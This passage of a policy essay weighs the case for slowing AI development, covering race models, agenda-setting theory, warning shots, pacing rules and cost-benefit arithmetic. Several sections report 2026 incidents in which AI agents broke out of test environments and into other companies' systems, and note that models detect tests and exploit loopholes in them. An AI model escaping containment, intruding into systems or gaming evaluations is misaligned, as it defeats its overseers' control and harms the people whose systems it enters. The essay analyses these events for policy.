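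Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan the analyses behind these patterns in advance, so the findings need to be replicated. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten both states. Leaders might respond more strongly to a shared catastrophe, but the participants knew the exact odds, which most governments will have to guess.

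### Why a national race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone with good grounds for a national race to superintelligence is already in the second game. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and above all concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions without defending them and work out what would follow.

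A state would struggle to win such a race without provoking a war. A decisive advantage over China or Russia would require a way to overcome their nuclear deterrent. A rational rival that saw this coming would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals had not noticed what superintelligence meant, but then they would not be racing and there would be no need to beat them. It could try to hide the project, but that would be very difficult at such a scale. Rivals might also hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety. Without good security, spies could steal the research and erase the American lead, but good security would give a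 rival more reason to attack.

A state that avoided war could still lose control of what it built. Katzke and Futerman reason that only a very sudden leap in capability would give a decisive advantage, because rivals would keep pace with gradual progress. A sudden leap would also leave the least time to work out how to control the system. If control failed, a system able to overpower any army would be loose. Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people in command of it enormous power over their own country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

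With dangers this large, mutual restraint is worth far more than a race. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Under these numbers, a state should show restraint if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think imperfect methods of checking compliance could be good enough.

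They also give an example in which racing is still rational. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they hold back. If they think China building it would be as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. Rivals need to trust each other before they will hold back, and *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models competing firms, finds that doubt about whether rivals are rational can be enough to cause a ruinous race. In one variation, fear makes matters worse because firms that already face severe danger from existing technology have little future left to protect, so a little more risk matters less to them.

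The argument also won't persuade people who reject its first premise. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, because he thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. If he is right, winning would not be decisive and rivals would have less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman recognise that most American policymakers want a general lead in technology and have not committed to a race to superintelligence. Officials who want that lead can press for each new model as soon as possible, and so help bring general AI closer, without ever deciding to race for it.

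### When knowing more about rivals adds to the danger

An older model suggests that some kinds of openness can be harmful, even though openness seems a natural way to build trust. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

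A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Teams with no enmity don't mind who wins, while at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1. Adding teams (*n*) or enmity (*e*) therefore makes disaster more likely. If everyone's capabilities are public, the winning team's safety level is its lead over the next team divided by the enmity, again capped at 1. The table applies these formulas, from Armstrong and colleagues, to a race between two teams.

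| Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if teams know only their own | Risk if everything is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability. They can't tell when the race is close, whereas a team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. More information doesn't always add danger, however. In the last row, where enmity and the importance of skill are both low, making every team's capability public is safer than letting each team know only its own.

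Military interest would enter this model mainly as enmity. If μ is 1 and neither team knows its own or the other's capability, raising the enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from zero to 50 per cent. These figures depend on the strong assumptions that no team can drop out of the race and that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. The model therefore describes how carefully states would race once they had decided to, but not whether they would race at all.

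This also helps reconcile it with *The Manhattan Trap*. An inspection that shows whether a rival is building superintelligence at all can support mutual restraint, but detailed information about how close the rival is would be useful mainly to states already racing, and may make them more reckless.

### Whether a faster race could be safer

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about whether speed is itself dangerous. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger comes before general AI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals' systems can do. She builds on Robert Jervis's 1978 account of how uncertainty drives the security dilemma, and compares the coming period with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misread each other through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.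 If general AI arrived sooner, the period of uncertainty would be shorter.

Kreps also expects general AI to make crises easier to manage. She describes it as a system that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. Leaders could use it to predict, for instance, how a rival would respond to sanctions or whether a blockade would lead to war. If rival governments used similar methods, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move. This requires states to be able to see one another's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. Kreps admits that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it, and that China might choose secrecy.

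Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that competition is already making developers careless. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testing before a release had shrunk to days or weeks, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change, but points out that companies still released models with faults they could easily have found.

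He fears the consequences will grow as armed forces adopt the technology. Automated systems on two sides might escalate a clash before any leader could intervene, much as trading programs escalated the stock market crash of May 2010. A state might strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons, or people might lose control of a frontier system. He wants governments to agree on minimum standards, ways of checking compliance and incentives to take part.

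Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about how much time is left. Kreps assumed that full general AI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, unless someone made a serious effort to prevent it. Speeding up could remove many years of uncertainty on her timetable, but only a few months on his, and developers need those months for testing.

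Kreps and Brundage also disagree about whether states in a race would reveal enough for faster development to reduce uncertainty. Kreps assumes a moderate amount of openness, while Brundage thinks competition and secrecy encourage each side to assume the worst about the other. The results of Armstrong and colleagues raise a further problem for Kreps, since two hostile rivals could learn that they were nearly level from the signs of progress she wants states to share. The uncertainty might also continue after general AI arrived, because states could still hide improved versions and would have more reason to if the systems were militarily valuable.

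Kreps and Brundage disagree most about control. Kreps treats general AI as a forecasting tool that may sometimes make mistakes, and proposes testing it early and agreeing on what to do when it goes wrong. Brundage believes that developers do not yet know how to make such systems reliably do what people want. The break-ins by AI companies' own models in 2026 support his view. The period in which he predicted general AI would arrive ends in about a year.

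## The view that governments act only after harm is visible

Brundage's forecast leaves governments little time to respond to dangers that have so far appeared mainly in tests and arguments. Many people doubt that governments can do so, because they think politicians respond only to harm that voters have already noticed. On this view, general AI will have to hurt a lot of people before anyone restrains it. Political scientists' research on how governments choose which problems to deal with supports only part of this view.

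### A problem, a solution and an opportunity

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon described federal policymaking as three separate streams. In the problem stream, issues compete for attention and officials take up only a few. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest groups work on proposals, often for years. The politics stream determines whether the people in power have a motive and an opportunity to adopt a proposal, which may require a shift in the public mood, a new government or a new balance in Congress. Major change becomes likely when all three streams come together in what Kingdon called a window of opportunity. Cairney and Zahariadis write in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016) that most windows close before anyone can use them.

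A solution often has to exist before officials notice the problem, because their attention shifts before anyone can design a policy. Cairney and Zahariadis also conclude from Kingdon's work that attention to a problem may grow and last only when policymakers know that a solution already exists. This is a difficulty for general AI, because without a way to make a safety case for much stronger models, officials who take the danger seriously are left with expensive remedies such as a pause.

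Visible harm is one of several things that can draw attention to a problem. Officials also watch indicators, such as accident statistics, and hear how existing programmes are working. In principle, a steep rise in AI systems' scores on hacking or biology tests could alert them before anyone is hurt.

Kingdon's framework is easier to apply after a decision than before one, since a researcher can always explain inaction by saying that one of the streams was missing. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, but they also report complaints that researchers use its terms in different senses. About two-thirds of those articles concern health, governance or the environment. Defence is one of many subjects that share the last fifth, so the framework has rarely been tested on security agencies, which may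 behave differently. An American president can usually raise an issue but cannot produce a solution or get it through Congress alone, though Cairney and Zahariadis note that foreign policy may be an exception. If the White House came to see general AI as a matter of national security, it could supply the attention, the remedy and the motive by itself.

### What disasters change

Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, studied what happens after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls them focusing events, sudden calamities that draw the attention of citizens and policymakers. Birkland (1998) reports in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that most of them change which issues dominate debate in their field. Whether policy then changes depends heavily on the organised groups in the field, some of which try to widen the issue while others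 try to contain it. A disaster is most likely to produce a new law where a well-organised group already has a proposal.

The *Exxon Valdez* spill is one case in which visible harm led to legislation. In March 1989 the tanker ran aground off Alaska and spilled millions of gallons of oil. According to Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), Congress had been deadlocked for fourteen years over legislation on oil spill cleanup, and public outrage at the highly visible damage ended the deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. Legislators did not have to start from nothing, because years of argument had shown them their options.

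Birkland contrasts this with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and nuclear power was already bitterly divisive. An AI system that breaks into a company's servers looks more like Three Mile Island than an oil spill. It leaves no visible damage to photograph, experts may disagree about how close it came to causing something worse, and the public may learn of it only when a company chooses to publish a report.

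### How an issue becomes a security emergency

Kingdon and Birkland mostly describe ordinary politics. Securitisation theory, which scholars in Copenhagen developed from the late 1980s, concerns the moment when a government sets ordinary politics aside. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, set out the usual sequence. A speaker, such as a president or the head of an agency, declares that something threatens the survival of the state, its people or something else the audience values. If the audience accepts the claim, the government can take exceptional measures it could not have justified before. The attempt can fail, for example because the audience does not regard the speaker as legitimate.

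The 2003 invasion of Iraq followed these steps. President George W. Bush convinced most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) cites this as evidence that security issues need not reflect material facts. In Britain, Prime Minister Tony Blair failed to persuade the public, but Parliament agreed to the war. Balzacq and colleagues therefore distinguish moral support from a formal mandate, and advise researchers to look for the "enabling audience", the people whose consent lets the government act.

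Different AI measures need the support of different people. A few officials can impose an export control, but a law requiring a licence to train frontier models would have to pass both houses of Congress.

Iraq is also a counterexample to the claim that governments wait for visible harm. The United States and Britain went to war over weapons that nobody had used against them and that inspectors later failed to find. But Bush and Blair could point to a hostile ruler, and Americans had recently lived through the attacks of September 2001. The case shows that a speculative threat can lead governments to act when it comes with an enemy. It is weaker evidence that they would act on a technology that might go wrong by itself.

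Securitisation theory has a measurement problem much like Kingdon's. Its founders gave only vague criteria for judging whether an audience has accepted a claim. Some researchers treat a change in policy as the sign of acceptance, but then they can't also use acceptance to explain the change.

Most of the theorists also think securitisation should be avoided. Ole Wæver, who coined the term, warned that leaders can use talk of security to gain control over an issue and escape democratic scrutiny. People who want security agencies to slow AI are inviting this, and they would have little say over whether the resulting measures slowed AI or sped it up.

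### When abstract threats succeed

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, uses securitisation theory to predict which claims about AI will succeed. He describes general AI as systems that match or exceed human proficiency across varied fields, and sorts it by the institutions that build it. "Low-AGI" is commercial and open to public view, and he includes today's consumer models in it. "High-AGI" is secret and built by states for armed forces and intelligence agencies.

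Max bases his prediction on construal-level theory, a psychological theory that people think about nearby things in detail and distant things in abstractions. Someone who works with a chatbot every day knows what it gets wrong, and will compare any claim that it threatens civilisation with that experience. Hardly anyone has used a rival state's classified system, so people have little experience to compare with even the most frightening account of it. Max concludes that abstract threat claims succeed more easily when they are about secret state AI than when they are about commercial models.

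If he is right, the lack of visible harm can help a warning succeed, which contradicts the claim that governments act only after harm is visible. His main example is the American export controls of October 2022, which cut China off from advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chip exports had been an ordinary matter of commercial licensing, but American officials made them a national security issue before any attack, because of what Chinese armed forces might do with AI.

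If Max is right, American officials are less likely to slow development at home. They can use American frontier models but cannot see China's military programmes, so they should find the Chinese programmes easier to fear. That fear gives them a reason to speed up American companies' work. Max also notes that governments can make AI easier to fear by moving its development into classified programmes, where outsiders cannot see it. A secret national project could therefore make it harder for each side to correct its worst assumptions about the other.

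Max supports his argument with theory and selected examples, and leaves it to later research to test whether psychological distance affects decisions about AI. In 2026, some of the strongest calls to slow down came from AI companies' own executives and researchers. This fits poorly with his expectation that people who work closely with commercial models will resist talk of catastrophe because they see gradual improvements and manageable risks. Working closely with a model may reassure people about its present faults but still leave them frightened by how fast it is improving.

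### Warning shots and fire alarms

For commercial models, an incident may matter more than an argument because it would give users and officials a bad experience to weigh against their good ones. People who hope for a warning shot assume that AI will improve gradually enough for a fairly weak system to fail dangerously before a much stronger one exists, and that officials will then restrict development in time.

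*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer for general readers, distinguishes a warning shot, which shows danger, from a fire alarm, which signals that general AI is close. An AI that tried to break out of a laboratory would be a warning shot. A gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as a fire alarm if people had widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow.

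The comparison with fire alarms comes from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answered people who wanted to postpone work on the problem until general AI was nearer. He drew on a psychology experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were sitting. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with others who ignored the smoke were much less likely to react. He thought they saw the smoke but held back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that leaving the building is now acceptable.

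Yudkowsky thinks there may never be a widely accepted sign that general AI is near. At various times people proposed that it would be near once computers could beat the best chess or Go players, pass for human in conversation, make art or drive cars. Computers have now done all of these things, and none became a generally accepted sign. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, quotes him as saying that anyone who waits for such a sign will usually "not act at all until after it's essentially over".

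His argument is about whether general AI is near, so it does not rule out governments acting after an accident with many victims. It applies better to ambiguous incidents, after which an alarmed official still has to worry that colleagues will laugh. Alarm has also become more respectable since 2017, though no single event made it so. The people who now express it still disagree about what a model would have to do before its developer must stop.

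### How a warning shot could be wasted

After an incident, rivals of the company involved benefit from saying that it was careless and they are not, which may be true. When a model breaks out during a security test, as happened in several of the 2026 cases, critics can blame how the test was set up. Blaming someone helps draw attention to an incident, because a story with a culprit is easy to tell. But a government that accepts the story will probably fine or sue one firm while all the others keep training models.

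Incidents can also become routine. By the fourth break-in within a few months, editors and politicians know roughly what the report will contain, and if nobody has died they may treat the break-in as a normal consequence of using the technology. But small incidents that changed nothing when they occurred might also make a larger one more influential. Cairney and Zahariadis, citing Kingdon, report that a major event tends to hold attention only when it reinforces a problem already in the back of people's minds.

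When governments do respond, they often write rules against the kind of harm that has just happened. The Oil Pollution Act dealt with spills and who pays for them, and did not try to reduce the amount of oil Americans shipped or burned. Similarly, if an AI agent escapes from a badly isolated test, the obvious rule is to isolate tests better. If a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen, the obvious rule is to limit who may use such models. Both rules could be worth having, but neither would stop a company from training a stronger system.

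An incident may also come too late for governments to respond effectively. Congress took about seventeen months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill, even though the damage was plain to see and the remedy had been argued over for fourteen years. In seventeen months, an AI company can train and release a new generation of models. The first unmistakable failure might also come from a system that is already too capable to contain, which would be too late for the failure to serve as a warning.

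Worse, a frightening incident also shows how powerful a system is. A general who reads that a model broke into well-defended networks may conclude that the model is dangerous, but may equally conclude that the armed forces need a similar one before an adversary has it.

### Having a plan ready

Most of these failures are more likely when officials have to improvise, so the usual advice is to prepare in advance. Kingdon found that successful advocates wait in and around government with a solution ready until a suitable problem comes along. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018) reduces their method to framing the problem, having a solution ready, and acting when policymakers have the motive and opportunity to choose it.

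According to Kingdon, a prepared solution survives when specialists think it would work and can accept the values behind it, when its cost seems tolerable, and when the public and elected leaders are likely to go along with it. Advocates often spend years revising a plan to meet these conditions. A demand to halt all AI research would fail most of them today, but the narrower rule Wiblin favours, on securing model weights, might meet them.

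A plan for a serious incident with a frontier model would need at least the parts in this table, each of which addresses one way a warning can be wasted.

| Part of the plan | What officials would settle beforehand | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which behaviour counts, whichever company's model shows it | Treating the incident as one firm's carelessness |
| Investigation | Who may inspect the model and its logs, and when they must publish | Incidents that become routine because nobody explains them |
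| Measures | Separate draft rules for training, release and use | Rules that fit only the last accident |
| Authority | Which existing powers apply at once, and a finished bill for the rest | Acting too late |
| Conditions for lifting | Tests that developers must pass before they resume | A pause that lapses when attention fades |
| Message to rivals | What to tell China, and what to ask of it | A race set off by the incident |

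The hardest things to settle in a plan to stop training will probably be its legal authority and how to identify the training runs it covers. Existing American powers alone would leave the next model largely unaffected, so the plan needs a bill that congressional staff have already drafted and argued over.

Preparing a policy does not give politicians a motive to adopt it. Kingdon observed that often only a new government or a new balance in Congress provides one. The elections of November 2026 changed the balance in Congress, but Trump can still veto a bill. Supporters of a slowdown also face competitors, because anyone can attach a prepared solution to a new problem. The defence department has already published its strategy for adopting new models faster, and if officials blamed an incident on a foreign power, they could turn to that strategy the same day.

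## Whether distant or present dangers should come first

Supporters of a slowdown who want a plan ready before an incident have to persuade officials to spend time and money on a danger that may never arrive. The same officials are already dealing with fraud, hacking and surveillance that AI makes easier. Some researchers and company employees think governments must act on the larger dangers without waiting for proof, because proof may come only once the harm is happening. Others think policy should start from harms people can observe, and should make society better able to withstand them. The two groups give much of the same practical advice, but they disagree about whether a government should stop a company from training a model.

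### Why proof may come too late

The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe arises because developers can improve a model within months, but researchers need longer to find out what it does to society. Much of the evidence therefore concerns models that developers have already replaced. Bengio and colleagues' own survey, which covers evidence published before December 2025, found that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control lastingly. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into other companies' systems. Those companies recovered, so the finding may still have been correct, but it gave officials little warning of the breakout.

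Waiting to act doesn't guarantee better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. In the other direction, high test scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. Bengio and colleagues recommend no policy, and people on both sides of the argument can cite them.

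The case for acting early also depends on how long governments take. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises Amodei's earlier preference for requiring transparency first and adding binding rules once there was evidence for them. California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, in September 2025, almost three years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Amodei expected "powerful AI" within one or two years. If he was right, a government that waited for the transparency reports before drafting anything stronger would probably finish too late.

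### Rules that wait for a capability

A government can also agree now on an if-then rule, which takes effect only when a stated condition is met, for example when tests show that a model can break into well-defended networks without help. The developer might then have to guard the model's weights better, hold back the release, or stop training.

In *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Fist and Khan point out that people disagree about slowing AI research partly because they make different predictions about how far AI can automate it. A rule that applies only once models pass a threshold could make agreement easier, because someone who expects models never to reach that threshold should lose little by accepting the rule.

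An early version, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed that a developer pause certain research and development if its model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would learn of the result and pause related work, so the first company would not lose ground by being honest. More recently, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly defined "pacing" as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level.

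The threshold that triggers regulation is hard to define. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its R1 system, which competed with the best systems of the time. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) uses this case to argue that an agency should define which models a law covers and update the definition as the technology changes. Measuring capability directly would avoid relying on training cost, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

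Enforcement may be harder still, because a model that has just crossed a threshold for hacking is worth more to its developer and to the armed forces than any earlier model. Both would have reason to argue that the test was wrong or the threshold too low.

### Preparing to decide later

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, would rather governments prepare to regulate AI than regulate it now. Their argument concerns "transformative" AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They assume that there is a real possibility of such AI within ten years and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that governments will need years to build the capacity for it.

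The "radical" part is that they want governments to spend almost without limit on gathering information and hiring experts, and to worry only about harm to innovation. They argue that the stakes are large enough to justify spending money on a measure even if there is a 95 per cent chance it will be wasted. Many of the measures are cheap. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, which the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also want a reserve of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency, and federal protection for employees who report serious dangers. California's law protects only some employees, mainly those whose work concerns catastrophic risks.

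Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare before the danger is proven, but they oppose moratoriums and reject the strict precautionary principle, under which a developer would have to prove a system safe before building it. They argue that heavy regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries burned dirtier fuels instead. Technology can also make regulation obsolete, as personal computers did to most of a 1992 law on digital home taping soon after Congress passed it. They also expect that if democracies restricted AI research, authoritarian states would continue it.

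A weakness of their plan is that if building capacity takes years and general AI arrives in two, governments will have to decide before they are ready. Governments can also misuse this capacity. Winter and Bullock recognise this, and they left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They cite the defence department's treatment of Anthropic during a contract dispute as an example.

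### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of competing AI companies published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures when he reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Fist and Khan later put the number above 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

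The signatories write that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but no company or country wants to slow down alone. They do not ask for a slowdown now, but they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, according to experts, the companies want the government involved because it could verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules. One OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, also mentions antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their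 products.

Most employees did not sign. A tally that Mowshowitz reproduces put the signatories at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, though these figures are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Who signed is more informative than how many did, because the people who run research at rival companies rarely agree in public that their own work may need slowing. They know more about the next models than any official does. They also have an interest in a rule that would bind their competitors, so there is reason to be cautious about the details of any scheme they help to design.

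The evidence for the letter's central premise is mixed. Fist and Khan cite a simple forecast by METR that AI will do over 99 per cent of AI research and development tasks by 2032. They also note that Epoch AI's independent index of capabilities showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A shortage of computing power might keep progress at its present rate even if models did most of the research.

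Some people who want a slowdown think the letter is too weak. Nate Soares of MIRI objects to its opening statement that AI could make the world dramatically better but this "is not guaranteed". He says experts disagree over whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90, and that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed this much about its safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the letter understates the danger, but thinks a blunter one would have attracted fewer signatures.

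### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold the best-known version of the opposing view. In April 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity, cars and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. A new capability affects the economy only after companies build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a similar limit on development itself. Makers of self-driving cars have to test them in real traffic before they can correct the cars' failures, and few people want to be test subjects.

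If AI spreads this slowly, most failures should appear while they are still small. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb a shock and recover. They describe the middle course they consider most likely for AI, without assigning probabilities. In a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because its main harms would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality.

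The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about safety. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) considers whether AI is normal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks AI is unusual because even its developers do not know in advance what a model will be able to do. He concludes that governments need extraordinary powers to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

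Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply dated 21 May 2026, that slow adoption offers no protection against attackers, because a criminal can use a new model on the day it appears. How much harm misuse causes therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how well society has prepared.

They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more of the following features it has. It may rest on anticipated harm, especially when a milder alternative exists. It may restrict people not directly responsible for the harm, as when a ban on release burdens a developer and its honest customers because of what a few criminals might do. Or it may bypass the ordinary lawmaking process, for example through an emergency declaration. In their view, none of these features makes an intervention wrong, but each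 means the government needs a better justification.

They also doubt that such interventions would work. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes force, and it was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent for AI, because the main techniques are public and rival states can match a new capability within months. A policy of keeping a capability scarce fails once a single copy leaks, whereas resilience spreads the defence over many organisations. RAND similarly argues that a durable strategy depends more on how people deploy models than on how developers build them.

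This is a good argument against trying to keep a capability secret for ever, but a weaker one against slowing its arrival. Frontier training still depends on chips that a state can count, so a limit on training could delay a capability's first appearance even if rivals caught up quickly afterwards. A delay of a few months has some value if defenders use the time. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said development might have to slow so that society had time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

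The break-in supports both sides. Nobody had released the more capable of the two models involved, so the danger arose before any of the slow steps that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to its internal tests. Ordinary defences worked that time, against a system that was apparently trying to score well on a test.

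### What talk of security can hide

Other critics object to treating AI mainly as a security problem. In 2024 Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that policymakers' concern with hypothetical AI-made weapons, such as new pathogens, had drawn attention away from how armed forces already use AI for surveillance and choosing targets. Errors in those systems can already kill civilians, and the personal data in commercial models can help armed forces track people without their consent.

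On this view, it matters who gains from describing AI as a question of national survival. A company that builds a strategic asset can expect contracts and protection from foreign competitors, and it may face less scrutiny because its work is secret. A costly licence for training would also keep out smaller rivals. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes a related complaint from the employees, that the defence department was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" on limits to military use.

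This criticism concerns which harms receive attention, and does not show that the distant ones are unlikely. It also leads to different advice. Someone worried about surveillance and mistaken targets may want firm bans on particular uses of AI, which go well beyond the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Such bans could take effect without slowing the training of any model.

### A worked example

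Officials may neglect a danger even when acting on it would save more money than it costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster would cost $10 trillion, roughly a third of what the American economy produces in a year. A $50 billion precaution would avert a fifth of that loss, or $2 trillion.

If the disaster has a probability *p*, the precaution saves *p* × $2 trillion on average. It pays when that exceeds its cost:

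*p* > $50 billion ÷ $2,000 billion = 2.5 per cent

Now suppose an official counts only what happens during a single term of office, and that a fifth of the probability falls within that term. This would be so if the danger were spread evenly over twenty years and the term lasted four. The official counts savings of only a fifth as much, while the whole cost still falls within the term:

*p* > $50 billion ÷ (0.2 × $2,000 billion) = 12.5 per cent

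At any probability between 2.5 and 12.5 per cent, the country would gain from the precaution but the official would have reason to refuse it. At 5 per cent, for example, the precaution costs $50 billion and saves the country $100 billion on average. The official sees a saving of only $20 billion, which leaves a net loss of $30 billion.

The gap shrinks if the danger is close. If four fifths of the probability fell within the official's term, the official would need only about 3.1 per cent. People who expect general AI within a few years therefore have an argument that should appeal even to a selfish politician who believes their timetable.

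### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows *p*. Insurers can estimate the chance of a flood from past floods, but there are no past cases of general AI. Soares mentions estimates from 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent for the chance that civilisation ends, which would cost far more than $10 trillion. Anyone who accepts even the lowest estimate should pay for the precaution. But someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's outlook may think that policy should not be based on such poorly supported estimates. An official's decision therefore depends, in effect, on which expert they believe.

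The share of the loss that the precaution would prevent is just as uncertain. If the precaution prevented a twentieth of the loss instead of a fifth, the break-even probability would rise from 2.5 to 10 per cent. If it moved research to less careful developers, it might prevent none of the loss or make a disaster more likely.

Some scholars argue that extinction is an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it justifies any finite sacrifice to prevent it. Winter and Bullock answer that powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. There are then infinities on both sides, and the calculation no longer gives an answer.

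False alarms do harm beyond the $50 billion cost of the precaution. At a probability of 2.5 per cent, the disaster would not have happened in 39 cases out of 40, even without the precaution. The official who ordered it would then look foolish, as American politicians did after warning of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. People might also take the next warning less seriously. If the precaution delayed medicines or other benefits worth $150 billion, its total cost would be $200 billion.

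The break-even probability also depends on who pays for a precaution and who is protected. American taxpayers and companies might bear the whole cost of a precaution that protects people everywhere. If a quarter of the loss would fall on the United States, a government that counted only its own citizens would need a probability four times as high to justify the cost as one that counted everyone. The table gives the break-even probability under each assumption.

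| What the official counts | Probability at which the precaution pays |
|---|---|
| The whole loss over the whole period | 2.5% |
| The same, with $150 billion of delayed benefits added to the cost | 10% |
| Only the quarter of the loss that falls at home | 10% |
| Only the fifth of the probability that falls in one term | 12.5% |
| Only the loss at home during one term | 50% |

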